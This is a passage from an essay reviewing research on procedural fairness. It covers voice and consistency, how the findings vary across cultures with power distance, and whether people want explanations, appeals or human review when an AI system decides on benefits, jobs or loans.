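On these figures, procedures seem to matter about as much as results, a little less for how people feel about a particular result and a little more for how they feel about the organisation.

Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2023) did a similar analysis for politics in *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, pooling 69 samples with 50,814 people. The pooled correlation between believing that political procedures are fair and having favourable political attitudes was 0.43. It was higher for attitudes to institutions (0.51) than for attitudes to particular rules and decisions (0.40). A fair hearing might therefore improve the benefits office's general reputation more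 than it increases the roofer's acceptance of the decision to refuse him.

These correlations are between two sets of opinions, however, and an office can't directly choose what people think of its procedures. It can only change the procedures. In the experiment on religious symbols, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a one-unit rise in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. The effect that passes from the referendum to acceptance through perceived fairness is the product of the two:

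**0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.11**

A survey that measured only the second link would greatly exaggerate what the referendum achieved.

The outcome also affects how fair people think the procedure is. In 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, participants rated the process as significantly fairer when they got their way, even though the process was the same. Opinions of the procedure can therefore correlate with approval of the government even if procedures have no effect on approval. If getting one's way had a correlation of 0.6 with thinking the procedure fair and 0.7 with approving of the government, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between the two opinions, almost exactly what Gulevich and colleagues found. Causation can also run the other way, because people who already trust a government may assume that it acts fairly.

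The example shows that a correlation of this size is compatible with almost any effect of procedures on approval, including none. The experiments do show that procedures affect perceived fairness.

Meta-analyses are even less informative about voice alone. Gulevich and colleagues excluded experiments that changed a procedure without asking people how fair it was, and 67 papers because each examined only one norm of fairness. Colquitt and colleagues did look at process control separately and found that, by itself, it explained 26% of the variation in how fair people thought procedures were. After they adjusted for the fairness of the result and other features of the procedure, its standardised coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.26 for polite and respectful treatment.

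That is weak support for voice, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. One of the other features, with a coefficient of 0.30, was a set of six criteria from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. These include consistency, accuracy and lack of bias, but also taking account of the views of the groups affected, which is part of what people want from voice, and having some way to correct bad decisions, which is close to contestability. Voice may also work partly by making people feel respected, and the adjustment would remove that effect too.

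*Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013), a larger meta-analysis of 493 samples, found that employees who felt fairly treated did their jobs better and helped more at work. Trust, commitment and good relations with the employer seemed to explain the link. This suggests that fairness might earn goodwill that lasts beyond a single decision, which the Swedish experiments weren't designed to detect. But the meta-analysis again measured perceived fairness, so it doesn't show how much goodwill an employer would gain by giving employees a hearing.

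### When people are sure what is right

Some people care so much about the right outcome that the procedure hardly matters to them. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls their position a moral mandate, a strong moral stand that expresses values central to who they are.

In experiments on criminal justice, Skitka (2001) found that people thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent or acquit one they believed guilty, whether or not the investigation and trial had been fair. In a second experiment, people thought a guilty defendant's death was equally fair whether it was an execution after a trial or a killing by vigilantes. The procedure mattered only when it was unclear whether the defendant was guilty.

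Skitka (2002) explains such reactions with a value protection model, in which people are strongly motivated to defend positions tied to their identity. A result that goes against those positions can also damage people's view of the authority behind it. *Morality and justice* (Skitka, Bauman and Mullen, 2008) reports that whether an authority reaches the morally correct result affects how legitimate people later think it is. On this account, an authority can't rely on a fair procedure to protect its perceived legitimacy.

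In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice* (2008), Napier and Tyler questioned whether people with strong moral convictions stop caring about procedure when they judge fairness and decide whether to accept a decision. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that the evidence still supported their view. For people with strong moral convictions, their opinion of the procedure before they learned the decision had little or no effect on whether they accepted it.

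If researchers ask about the procedure only after the decision, people who like the result will tend to praise the procedure too, and it will look as though the procedure won them over. Skitka and Mullen avoid this problem by using opinions given before the decision, which makes their reply fairly convincing on whether people accept the outcome. They concede that even among people with a moral stake in the result, earlier opinions of the procedure sometimes predict later ones. So people may still recognise a procedure as fair while refusing to accept the result.

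The roofer's neighbours may not know whether he could do desk work, so a fair hearing on his disability claim could reassure them that the office had treated him properly. The roofer lives with the pain and may be certain that he can't work. If he also thinks it morally wrong to deny support to someone in his condition, he may judge the office entirely by its decision. A hearing might then improve the office's standing more with the public than with him.

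### Villages that voted

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports on a large field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. The experiment randomly assigned some villages to hold a direct vote and others to decide in meetings of representatives. Voting had only a small effect on which projects the villages chose, but it made villagers much more satisfied. They also saw greater benefits in the projects and were more willing to contribute to them.

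If the projects were nearly the same, most of the extra satisfaction must have come from the way the villages chose them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people care only about results. It also differs from the result in the Swedish classrooms, where replacing experts with a direct vote did not clearly increase acceptance. Perhaps a road or a well matters more to people than a class party. Satisfaction is also different from willingness to comply with a decision, and the countries may differ in power distance, or how far people accept that superiors decide alone.

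Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, compared secret-ballot referendums with customary consultation meetings in 250 Afghan villages. Local elites influenced the choices made at meetings, whereas referendum results mainly followed villagers' preferences. Villagers were more satisfied after referendums, but they may have liked the projects better as well as the procedure, so this experiment separates the two effects less clearly than Olken's does.

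Neither experiment tests voice alone, because a vote gives people control over the decision. The Afghan study compares a vote with a form of consultation, and the vote did better. Villagers may have wanted power as well as a hearing, or they may have seen that it was mostly elites who were heard at the meetings. A benefits office that held public meetings about the desk-work rule could have the same problem if doctors, employers and well-organised charities did most of the talking.

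## Whether the findings hold across cultures

Culture may be one reason voting seemed to matter more in Indonesian villages than in Swedish classrooms, and it could also affect how people react to being heard. Most of the voice experiments described so far used American or European participants.

Calling the voice effect universal could mean that it exists in every culture, is equally strong in each, or has the same cause in each. These claims need different evidence. People in two countries might both dislike being ignored, but one group might mind far more. Or both might mind equally but for different reasons, one because being ignored lowers their chances of winning and the other because it seems disrespectful.

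### Where people want to be heard

Thibaut and Walker's American participants preferred the adversarial procedure, and so did participants in France and Germany, whose courts don't use it. This suggests that the Americans didn't prefer it only because their own courts use it. Morris and Leung (1999) report in *Justice for All?* that studies in Britain, Hong Kong, Japan and Spain also found a preference for procedures that give the parties more process control.

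Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, looked at voice more directly. They asked 729 students in California, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute, then rate how far they had been able to present their views and how fairly it was resolved. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.58 among the Americans, 0.55 among the Germans and 0.54 in Hong Kong. When 345 American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary dispute, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.48.

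Being heard and being treated fairly were therefore correlated almost equally strongly in each group. But about nine in ten of the students who recalled a real dispute had relied mainly on persuasion or negotiation. Usually nobody had the authority to decide those disputes, whereas the benefits office does have authority over the roofer.

This is fairly good evidence that the voice effect exists in several rich countries in North America, Europe and East Asia, but we can infer little from it about many other places. *Organizational Justice Across Cultures* (Silva and Caetano, 2016) reviewed 60 empirical studies of fairness at work that each covered at least two countries. Only 12% of them included the Middle East, and 3% included sub-Saharan Africa.

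People who agree that a fair procedure lets them speak may still disagree about what counts as being allowed to speak. Morris and Leung point out that most recent studies compare people's impressions of having had a voice, not their reactions to the same event. They cite research in which Brazilian negotiators interrupted each other almost ten times as often as American or Japanese ones, so an interruption that seems rude in Tokyo may be ordinary conversation in São Paulo. Similarly, people in one country might see a comment box on a benefits form as a real chance to be heard, while people in another might find it dismissive.

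### How much people mind being left out

Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, tested whether people in different cultures react equally strongly to having no say. They expected the reaction to depend on power distance, or people's acceptance of hierarchy. On their theory, people object to having no say mainly when their culture's norms lead them to think they should have one.

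In two experiments, business and trade students imagined working for a company in upheaval under a new manager. Some read that the manager repeatedly consulted staff before deciding, and others read that the manager decided alone and then announced the decisions. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company and how much the manager tried to involve them. The table gives the average commitment ratings, then the difference that consultation made to each rating.

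| Students | Scale | Commitment, not consulted | Commitment, consulted | Gap in commitment | Gap in perceived involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1–5 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 | 2.46 |
| China | 1–5 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| United States | 1–7 | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 | 4.73 |
| Mexico | 1–7 | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 | 2.63 |

The American students scored lower on power distance than the Chinese or Mexican students, and being left out reduced their commitment more. The reduction was almost three times as large for the Americans as for the Chinese. But the difference between the countries explained only 3% of the variation in commitment in that experiment and 2% in the other, because individual students varied widely for other reasons.

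The last column makes the result harder to interpret. Chinese students who read that the manager consulted nobody still rated the manager's effort to involve them at 2.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.60 among the Americans. Reading the story in English may have weakened its effect on the Chinese students, or they may have had a lower standard for involvement.

Dividing the gap in commitment by the gap in perceived involvement gives a rough measure of how strongly students reacted to the involvement they thought they had. For the Americans and Chinese, the calculation is:

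**United States: 0.94 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 0.38**

**China: 0.33 ÷ 0.66 = 0.50**

In the other experiment, the figures are 0.32 for the Americans and 0.38 for the Mexicans. On this measure, the Chinese and Mexican students reacted at least as strongly as the Americans, but they saw less difference between the two managers.

Brockner and colleagues checked for this in another way, by relating each student's commitment to how involved that student felt. The link was stronger in the United States than in China, but the difference between the United States and Mexico was not statistically significant. Neither check is decisive, because the division assumes that the story affected commitment only by making students feel involved or excluded, and the researchers' check includes differences between students who read the same story. A trusting student might see more involvement and feel more committed whichever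 story they read.

### Disputes and a factory

Brockner and colleagues also asked 450 students in Germany and Hong Kong about a real dispute, to avoid relying on imaginary managers. They measured satisfaction with how the dispute was resolved instead of commitment to an employer. The correlation between having had a voice and being satisfied was 0.70 in Germany, where power distance was lower, and 0.50 in Hong Kong.

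Lind and colleagues had studied students at the same two universities and found almost no difference in how closely voice was linked to fairness. Perhaps students in both places used voice to judge fairness, but the Germans' satisfaction depended on it more. Strictly speaking, the voice effect concerns fairness, which none of Brockner and colleagues' four studies measured. Those studies show that the consequences of having no say may vary even where people agree that it is unfair.

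The final study took place at a single pharmaceutical manufacturer in Guangzhou, in southern China. The researchers asked 253 employees how much say they had in their work unit and had supervisors rate their performance. Among employees low in power distance, having more say correlated with greater commitment (0.38), job satisfaction (0.35) and intention to stay (0.27), and with better performance (0.21). Among those high in power distance, none of the correlations was above 0.08. For performance, the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

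The main voice question measured "say or influence", so some of these employees may have been reporting decision control. People who like their jobs may also believe they have more influence than they do. But the study shows how much people in one Chinese workplace can differ, which is a reason not to equate culture with nationality.

In all three comparisons between countries, nationality no longer made a significant difference to the effect of voice once the researchers took account of each person's own power distance. In the Chinese and American experiment, however, individual power distance made no significant difference either when they tested both together, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The other two comparisons support power distance as the explanation. Lam, Schaubroeck and Aryee likewise found, in *Relationship between organisational justice and employee outcomes*,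 that power distance, not country, affected how strongly perceived justice was linked to satisfaction, performance and absenteeism in the United States and Hong Kong.

National averages can be a poor guide to individuals. If power distance scores in the American and Mexican experiment followed bell curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen American would have scored higher than a randomly chosen Mexican nearly three times in ten. A benefits office that offered hearings only to claimants from supposedly egalitarian cultures would be unfair, and it would also misjudge many people.

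### Even-handed rules

People high in power distance may care about a part of fairness other than having a say. Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014), in *Voice or Consistency?*, suspected that such people would care more than others about whether a superior applied the same rules to everyone. If so, an AI that applies rules consistently might suit them better than a manager who listens.

Their first study compared 158 students from Austria, Germany and Australia with 100 from seven Asian countries. Each student imagined a new manager reallocating offices after a merger, and read that the manager consulted staff, ignored them, followed clear criteria or decided unpredictably. In the table, a larger number means a bigger rise in trust in the manager.

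| What the manager did | Students from low power distance countries | Students from high power distance countries |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted staff instead of ignoring them | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Followed clear criteria instead of deciding unpredictably | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Consultation clearly mattered to the Austrian, German and Australian students, but its effect among the Asian students was too small to be statistically significant. Clear criteria mattered to both groups. The students' thoughts of leaving the company followed much the same pattern.

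The researchers then measured power distance among 161 Austrian employees and asked them to rate the fairness of two supervisors on a scale from 1 to 7. One made cost-cutting decisions without consulting staff, and the other graded presentations in a way that seemed arbitrary. Employees low in power distance rated the supervisor who did not consult staff 2.28 on average, compared with 2.97 among those high in power distance. The two groups' ratings of the arbitrary grader did not differ significantly.

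People high in power distance minded having no say less than others did, but they did not care more about consistency. Their average of 2.97 is still well below the middle of the scale, so they too thought it unfair for the supervisor to decide alone. The two supervisors also differed in other ways (one was cutting costs and the other announced grades in public), so the study is better for comparing groups of employees than for ranking the two kinds of unfairness.

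This gives some support to people who think that AI's even-handedness will make up for not listening. But in the first study, staff could also easily understand the manager who followed clear criteria, and could retrace the decision. An AI might treat identical claims identically while the roofer saw no pattern in its decisions, so it could seem to him like the arbitrary grader. Because people value consistency, the office has a reason to publish its rules and justify its refusals, and it can do both while also hearing claimants.

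### Whether the cause is the same

Lind and colleagues also tried to find out why being heard makes a process seem fairer. They expected it to work through three impressions: that the other people involved care about your needs (trust), treat you with dignity (status recognition), and decide on the facts (neutrality).

Adjusting for these impressions almost eliminated the link between voice and fairness. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.10 for the real disputes and from 0.40 to 0.03 for the imaginary one. The pattern was broadly similar across the countries. The one significant difference was that status recognition mattered more to the American participants' judgements of fairness than to the Japanese participants' judgements.

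The support for the group-value theory in these four places may be weaker than it looks, because the measure of trust overlaps with voice. It included the statement "What I wanted was considered in arriving at a solution," which Brockner and colleagues used to measure voice. Adjusting for trust may therefore have removed part of voice itself, much as adjusting for felt control may have removed part of felt respect in the 1990 experiment.

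That can't explain the whole result, because in the imaginary dispute trust added almost nothing and the other two impressions explained most of the effect. However, the researchers ended up measuring neutrality in that study only by whether the outcome would accurately reflect the facts. If people like having a voice because it leads to more accurate decisions, an instrumentalist could cite the neutrality finding as support.

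Some evidence also suggests that voice matters for different reasons in different cultures. Silva and Caetano describe a 2001 study by Blader, Chang and Tyler, in which American workers judged procedures mainly by how authorities treated them. Workers in Taiwan weighed treatment and practical matters, such as control and favourable outcomes, more evenly. It therefore remains unproven that voice matters for the same reasons everywhere, and the theories about those reasons are hard to separate even within one country.

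### Not wanting a say or not expecting one

People high in power distance may care less about having a say, or they may want a say but not expect to get one. If claimants have never met an official who listened, their silence is poor evidence that they don't want to be heard, and so a poor reason to skip hearings.

Experiments show that either explanation could work. Brockner and colleagues describe one by Greenberg, Eskew and Miles, who told some students that having a say in grading was normal and told others that it was not. Having little say made the process seem less fair, especially to students who thought a say was normal. Summereder and colleagues cite research by Avery and Quiñones in which having a say affected fairness ratings only among people who considered it important.

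"Expecting" a say can mean predicting that one will have it or thinking that one should. The roofer might predict that the office will ignore him and still think it ought to listen. Most questions about power distance concern what is right, such as whether employees should question people in authority, rather than what is likely. This suggests that people who score highly are not only pessimistic about getting a say but feel less entitled to one. But people may come to think that they have no right to something they have never had.

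Some of the best evidence that people would speak up if they thought it safe comes from *Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005), which used a survey of 136,018 employees of one multinational company in 24 countries. The researchers compared how often employees in the company's 421 local units chose "no opinion" when asked about matters such as management and performance reviews.

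In countries low in power distance, units that involved staff in more formal activities, such as quality management meetings, had fewer of these answers. In countries high in power distance, formal involvement made no significant difference unless staff also thought that managers welcomed suggestions and wouldn't punish criticism.

An employee who ticks "no opinion" may really have none, and some units may hold more meetings because their staff are talkative. Still, the results fit the idea that many people in hierarchical cultures have something to say but need convincing that someone wants to hear it. If so, when few claimants submit statements, it might be because the benefits office hasn't convinced them that it wants to hear from them.

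Brockner and colleagues' experiments also don't suggest that consultation puts such people off. Chinese and Mexican students with a manager who consulted them were about as committed as the Americans, and the small differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

### Who took part

Many of these findings come from comparisons of two countries, which may differ in wealth, language and legal system as well as power distance. Almost half of the empirical studies that Silva and Caetano reviewed covered only two countries. The United States appeared in 73% of the studies, and China or Hong Kong in 60%. Only 19% measured cultural values, while most used nationality as a stand-in. Brockner and colleagues did measure power distance, but in their Chinese and American experiment the answers to its four questions were barely correlated within either country.

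The Chinese students were taking a trade course taught in English, and the Asian students in Summereder and colleagues' study were at a university in Australia, so both groups may have been more used to Western ideas about authority than other people in their home countries. If so, the studies would understate the differences between cultures. Most of the other participants were students or employees, and a student imagining a difficult manager has much less at stake than someone who has just lost a disability claim.

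The same question can also mean different things in different countries. Lind and colleagues dropped a question about bringing issues into the open from their measure of neutrality because it didn't fit well with the rest of the measure in Hong Kong or Japan. People there may have been less likely to see open confrontation as a way to reach the facts. Only one of the studies in Silva and Caetano's review formally tested whether its questions measured the same thing in each country.

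### From managers to machines

All these studies concern human managers or the parties to human disputes. There is little cross-national evidence about voice, appeals and human review in AI decisions, and the experiments on AI judges by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia used American participants. It is unclear whether a claimant in Guangzhou would mind less than one in Ohio if an AI refused their claim without asking for their side.

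The power distance results don't show whether the findings hold across cultures for AI decisions, because people who defer to a superior may not defer to software. They might if they see the AI as a tool of the ministry that runs it. But an AI has no age, rank or experience of office, and these may be what they respect in a superior. People also have fewer settled customs for dealing with AI than for dealing with superiors, so the first systems they encounter could shape what they expect from later ones.

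In a useful experiment, researchers would give people in several countries the same scenario, in which an AI with a given error rate refuses their claim. They would randomly vary whether the AI had invited the person to make a statement, whether the person could appeal, and whether a human would review the decision. They would also measure each person's power distance (how far they accept unequal power), and ask separately whether they wanted a say and whether they had expected one. Otherwise, researchers could easily conclude that people were content without a say when they just hadn't expected one.

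## Whether people want recourse from algorithms that make few mistakes

If people want a say only to correct mistakes, they should want it less as AI becomes more accurate. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether American job seekers valued several kinds of recourse, including an appeal, more in hiring systems that made more mistakes.

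### Choosing between two hiring systems

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between packages of features, whereas most people would probably say yes to everything if asked separately whether they wanted an explanation, an appeal and a human decision-maker. Wang and colleagues described two imaginary hiring systems and asked participants which they would rather be evaluated by. A computer picked each system's features at random. For example, one system might wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and offer no appeal, while the other wrongly rejected 30% but let a human review any rejection. Each of the 1,919 participants chose one system from each of eight pairs.

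Participants chose 57.9% of the systems that had an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't. Because the features were random, the two groups of systems were on average equally accurate and equally likely to involve a human. The appeal therefore raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
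|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision, after AI advice or screening | 27.2 |
| Appeal: a human reviews a rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out: applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation of the decision | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

These job seekers cared a great deal about accuracy. Having a human decide mattered to them about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

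The audit came last. It might help applicants as a group, but a rejected applicant can't use it to get their own case reconsidered. This suggests that people want the office to listen to them individually, as Waldron thinks it should, and that the public checks Lazar emphasises would not satisfy them.

### The value of an appeal at different error rates

The appeal is the best test of the instrumentalist prediction, because its most obvious use is to correct wrongful rejections. If people valued it only for that, and in proportion to the number of mistakes, it would be worth three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. Its average value of 15.6 points would then mean about 8 points for the most accurate systems and 23 for the least accurate, a rise of 15.6 points, but the actual rise was 0.1 points.

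A study can miss a real rise if it is small or noisy, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of changes compatible with the data, lay entirely within those limits.

| Feature | Change in its value as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval | Within 5 points? |
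|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human decision | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The 5-point limit is a judgement, and it is generous for the audit, which was worth only 6.8 points. The intervals are more informative. Suppose part of an appeal's value is fixed and the rest is proportional to the error rate. Even at the top of its interval, the proportional part would be worth only 2.2 points at a 20% error rate, or about a seventh of the appeal's average value. By the same calculation, the proportional part could make up to a fifth of the opt-out's value and almost half of the audit's. The evidence against the instrumentalist prediction is therefore strong for appeals and fairly weak for audits.

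The value of a human decision fell slightly when errors were most common, which is the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts. The fall may not mean much, because it was not statistically significant in an alternative analysis. Comparing the two ways of involving a human is more telling. A human can see every application if the AI only gives advice, but nobody sees the ones it rejects if it screens applicants first. Participants preferred the advisory arrangement by 3 points. That preference hardly changed with the error rate, even though a human who sees every application has more mistakes to catch when the AI makes more of them.

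### Other reasons for wanting an appeal

These results fit the idea that people value recourse as a sign of respect, but they don't establish it. Wang and colleagues point out that participants may have doubted whether appeals work in bad systems. Suppose they expected an appeal to correct 60% of mistakes in a system with a 10% error rate, but only 20% in one with a 30% error rate. In both, a qualified applicant would have a 6% chance of being wrongly rejected and then rescued:

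**10% × 60% = 30% × 20% = 6%**

The appeal would be equally valuable in both systems, even to someone who cared only about correcting mistakes. Participants were told that an appeal was available, but not how often appeals succeeded. Some may also have taken the appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

Or they may have wanted a second chance at the job whether or not the first decision was a mistake. An applicant whom the system correctly rejected can still hope that a human reviewer will be more generous. That motive is instrumental, but it concerns the outcome's favourability, not its quality, so it needn't grow with the share of wrongful rejections. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people want control because it improves their chance of a favourable result,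 and prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence than algorithms. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly.

But people sometimes want control of little practical use. Wang and colleagues cite *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. These people were using the algorithm themselves, so they had a little decision control, which is more than someone with only a right of appeal has.

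The simplest instrumental explanation may be that people don't work out how much an appeal is worth at each error rate. A job seeker might think "it could make a mistake about me, so I want an appeal" and stop there. Participants clearly noticed the error rates, since they chose 64% of the systems with the lowest rate and 36% of those with the highest. But seeing that 10% is better than 30% is much easier than calculating how much the value of an appeal changes between them.

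So the experiment is evidence against the view that people value recourse in proportion to the mistakes it could correct. It doesn't show whether they value it as a sign of respect, a second chance or a crude form of insurance.

### Systems that really do make few mistakes

Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, while the benefits office's AI wrongly refuses only about 2% of the people entitled to a benefit. People could value an appeal equally at every error rate from 10% to 30% and still value it much less at 2% or 0.1%, if they stop worrying once mistakes become rare enough. Someone who thinks good outcomes are enough to make a decision legitimate could therefore accept all of Wang and colleagues' findings but deny that they apply to a very accurate AI.

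There is some evidence that accuracy matters in this way. In *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked people how important it was to be able to understand AI decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, people valued this at every level of accuracy tested, but considered it less important as accuracy rose. But they were judging a range of applications as outsiders, and understanding a decision is different from being able to challenge it.

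Recourse also took no time or money in the hiring experiment, though in practice it takes both. People might accept a free, immediate appeal against an almost perfect system but refuse to wait two months for one or accept lower benefits to fund it.

Human review can also leave a person worse off. *Second Opinions* examines the lending platform LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human review. Those borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments helped predict who would default, so the reviewers seem to have noticed risks that the AI missed. That improves accuracy, but most people who ask for a human are hoping for a better outcome for themselves. An applicant who appeals a rejection usually has less to lose, but someone who opts for a human from the start could do worse than with the AI.

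Choosing a hiring system in a survey also differs from depending on one. Job seekers who dislike an employer's procedure may be able to apply elsewhere, yet some put up with it. On average, participants gave 2.85 out of 5 when asked whether employers who use AI in hiring have the right to decide this way, and 3.24 when asked whether they would apply to such employers. About 8% doubted that the practice was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. The roofer can't take his disability claim to a competing benefits office, so his applying is even weaker evidence that he accepts its procedures. His lack of alternatives might also make an appeal more valuable to him than to a job seeker.

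Researchers could test whether people want recourse from a nearly perfect system by repeating the experiment with error rates of 2%, 0.5% and 0.1%. They would need to tell participants how often appeals succeed and attach a delay or a fee to appealing. If participants still valued the appeal as much under these conditions, it would be much harder to explain their preference as a desire for protection against mistakes.

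### After a bad result

The job seekers made their choices without knowing whether either system would reject them, but in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) told participants how each decision had turned out. In nine online surveys, Americans read short descriptions of companies using algorithms for tasks such as choosing music, hiring staff and settling insurance claims. They rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to 100.

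| Result for the person affected | Average rating with no safeguard mentioned | Average rating with a right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad | −4.1 | 17.9 |

A right of appeal raised ratings by about 22 points when the result was bad and made no clear difference when it was good. Decisions with bad results still got lower ratings, but the right of appeal roughly halved the gap. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two columns seem to come from separate surveys with different participants. A single survey varied both results and safeguards. Averaged over good and bad results, decisions with a right of appeal scored about 8 points higher in that survey than decisions where the company only told people that a computer had made them.

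This result can be reconciled with the hiring experiment because the two studies varied different things. Martin and Waldman varied outcome favourability and found that an appeal matters more after a bad result. A bad result was usually one that the person didn't want, such as an insurer refusing to pay, and participants didn't learn whether the refusal was correct. Wang and colleagues varied outcome quality and found that an appeal matters equally however often the system errs.

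Both findings could therefore be true. People who lose may want an appeal whether or not the system is accurate. Brockner and Wiesenfeld similarly found that fair procedures matter most to people with bad results. If so, developers could not rely on accuracy to make appeals unnecessary, since even a perfect AI would have to refuse many people.

A right of appeal didn't help much when people objected to the basis of the decision. Some participants learned that the algorithm had partly relied on race. Its decisions then had an average rating of −34 without a right of appeal and −32 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, if the roofer thinks the desk-work rule is unjust, an appeal in which the office applies the same rule again may not improve his opinion of the office.

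The other safeguards did little to make decisions seem more legitimate. In one survey, decisions with an audit, an impact assessment or a professional overseeing the algorithm scored 3 to 7 points lower than decisions where the company only gave notice that a computer had decided. This drop mostly did not recur in three other surveys, but human oversight did not clearly raise ratings in any of the four. Human involvement did have a large effect on job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The results likely differ because the human made the final decision in that experiment, whereas the professional in Martin and Waldman's surveys only supervised the algorithm.

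### Appeals without much sense of a voice

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found that human oversight alone did not make a decision seem fairer. They asked 267 people to read a story in which a bank rejected Kim's online loan application. In some versions, a bank employee checked the decision if the algorithm's confidence in it was low. This did not change how fair participants thought the procedure was, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one.

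The researchers also varied what Kim could do about the rejection. In some versions, Kim could not contest it. In others, Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would reconsider. In the rest, Kim could ask for a human who had played no part in the original decision to make a new one, using only the information already in the application.

These two kinds of appeal closely match the two readings of "human voice". The first lets Kim speak, but a human may never hear what Kim says. In the second, a human makes the decision, but Kim can't add anything. People thought the procedure was considerably fairer with either kind of appeal than with none. There was no significant difference between the two kinds, but only about 90 people read each version, so the study could have missed a modest one.

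Part of the improvement in the fairness score was almost guaranteed. The score averaged the answers to seven questions, and the answer that changed by far the most was about whether the decision could be corrected. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal were partly repeating that information when they answered.

They were less convinced that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send objections, and −0.65 when a new human would decide. An appeal raised the ratings, but even people who had read that Kim could object tended to disagree that Kim had a voice. They may have thought that a real voice has to come before the decision, as it did for the students in the 1990 experiment who gave the highest fairness ratings. If so, people would not see a right to challenge a decision as a full replacement for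 a hearing.

Another possibility is that participants couldn't imagine the bank's system understanding an objection. It based its decision on ten items, such as income and credit score, and in 2023 many people would have pictured a program that could only put those numbers into a formula. Current AI can understand the argument in a letter and answer it. People who have used such systems may feel more able to have a say through them, so the low scores for voice could already be out of date. Martin and Waldman's surveys could be out of date for the same reason, because they described a program making predictions from data about people.

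An earlier study was less encouraging about appeals. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways for people to contest decisions by social media moderation algorithms. Yurrita and colleagues report that none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer. The title suggests one reason for the difference. People who believe a platform will do as it likes have little reason to think better of it for inviting objections, whereas a reader who knows nothing about Kim's bank may assume its appeals are genuine.

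Wang and colleagues report that in *What's the Appeal?* (2022), a study by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the kind of review and how quickly it happened than about who carried it out. But Yurrita and colleagues point out that comparing appeals with each other can't show how much better they are than no appeal.

### A reason that fits the case

Organisations can also make a refusal seem fairer by explaining it properly. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read three letters from public authorities, which refused an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants saw letters signed by a human, while others saw ones stating that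 the decision was fully automated. The letters gave either no reason or one of four kinds of reason.

The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with giving no reason.

| Kind of reason | In the daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
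| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | Centres further away might have had a place | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this person was refused | The chosen centres had no place free | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. They reduced the gap in favor of human decisions from about half a point to about 0.2 points, and in the asylum and university cases it was no longer statistically significant. An automated refusal with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal with none, so claimants might prefer a well-explained refusal from an AI to an unexplained one from an official. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, found that the gap between humans and machines also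 varies with the kind of decision.

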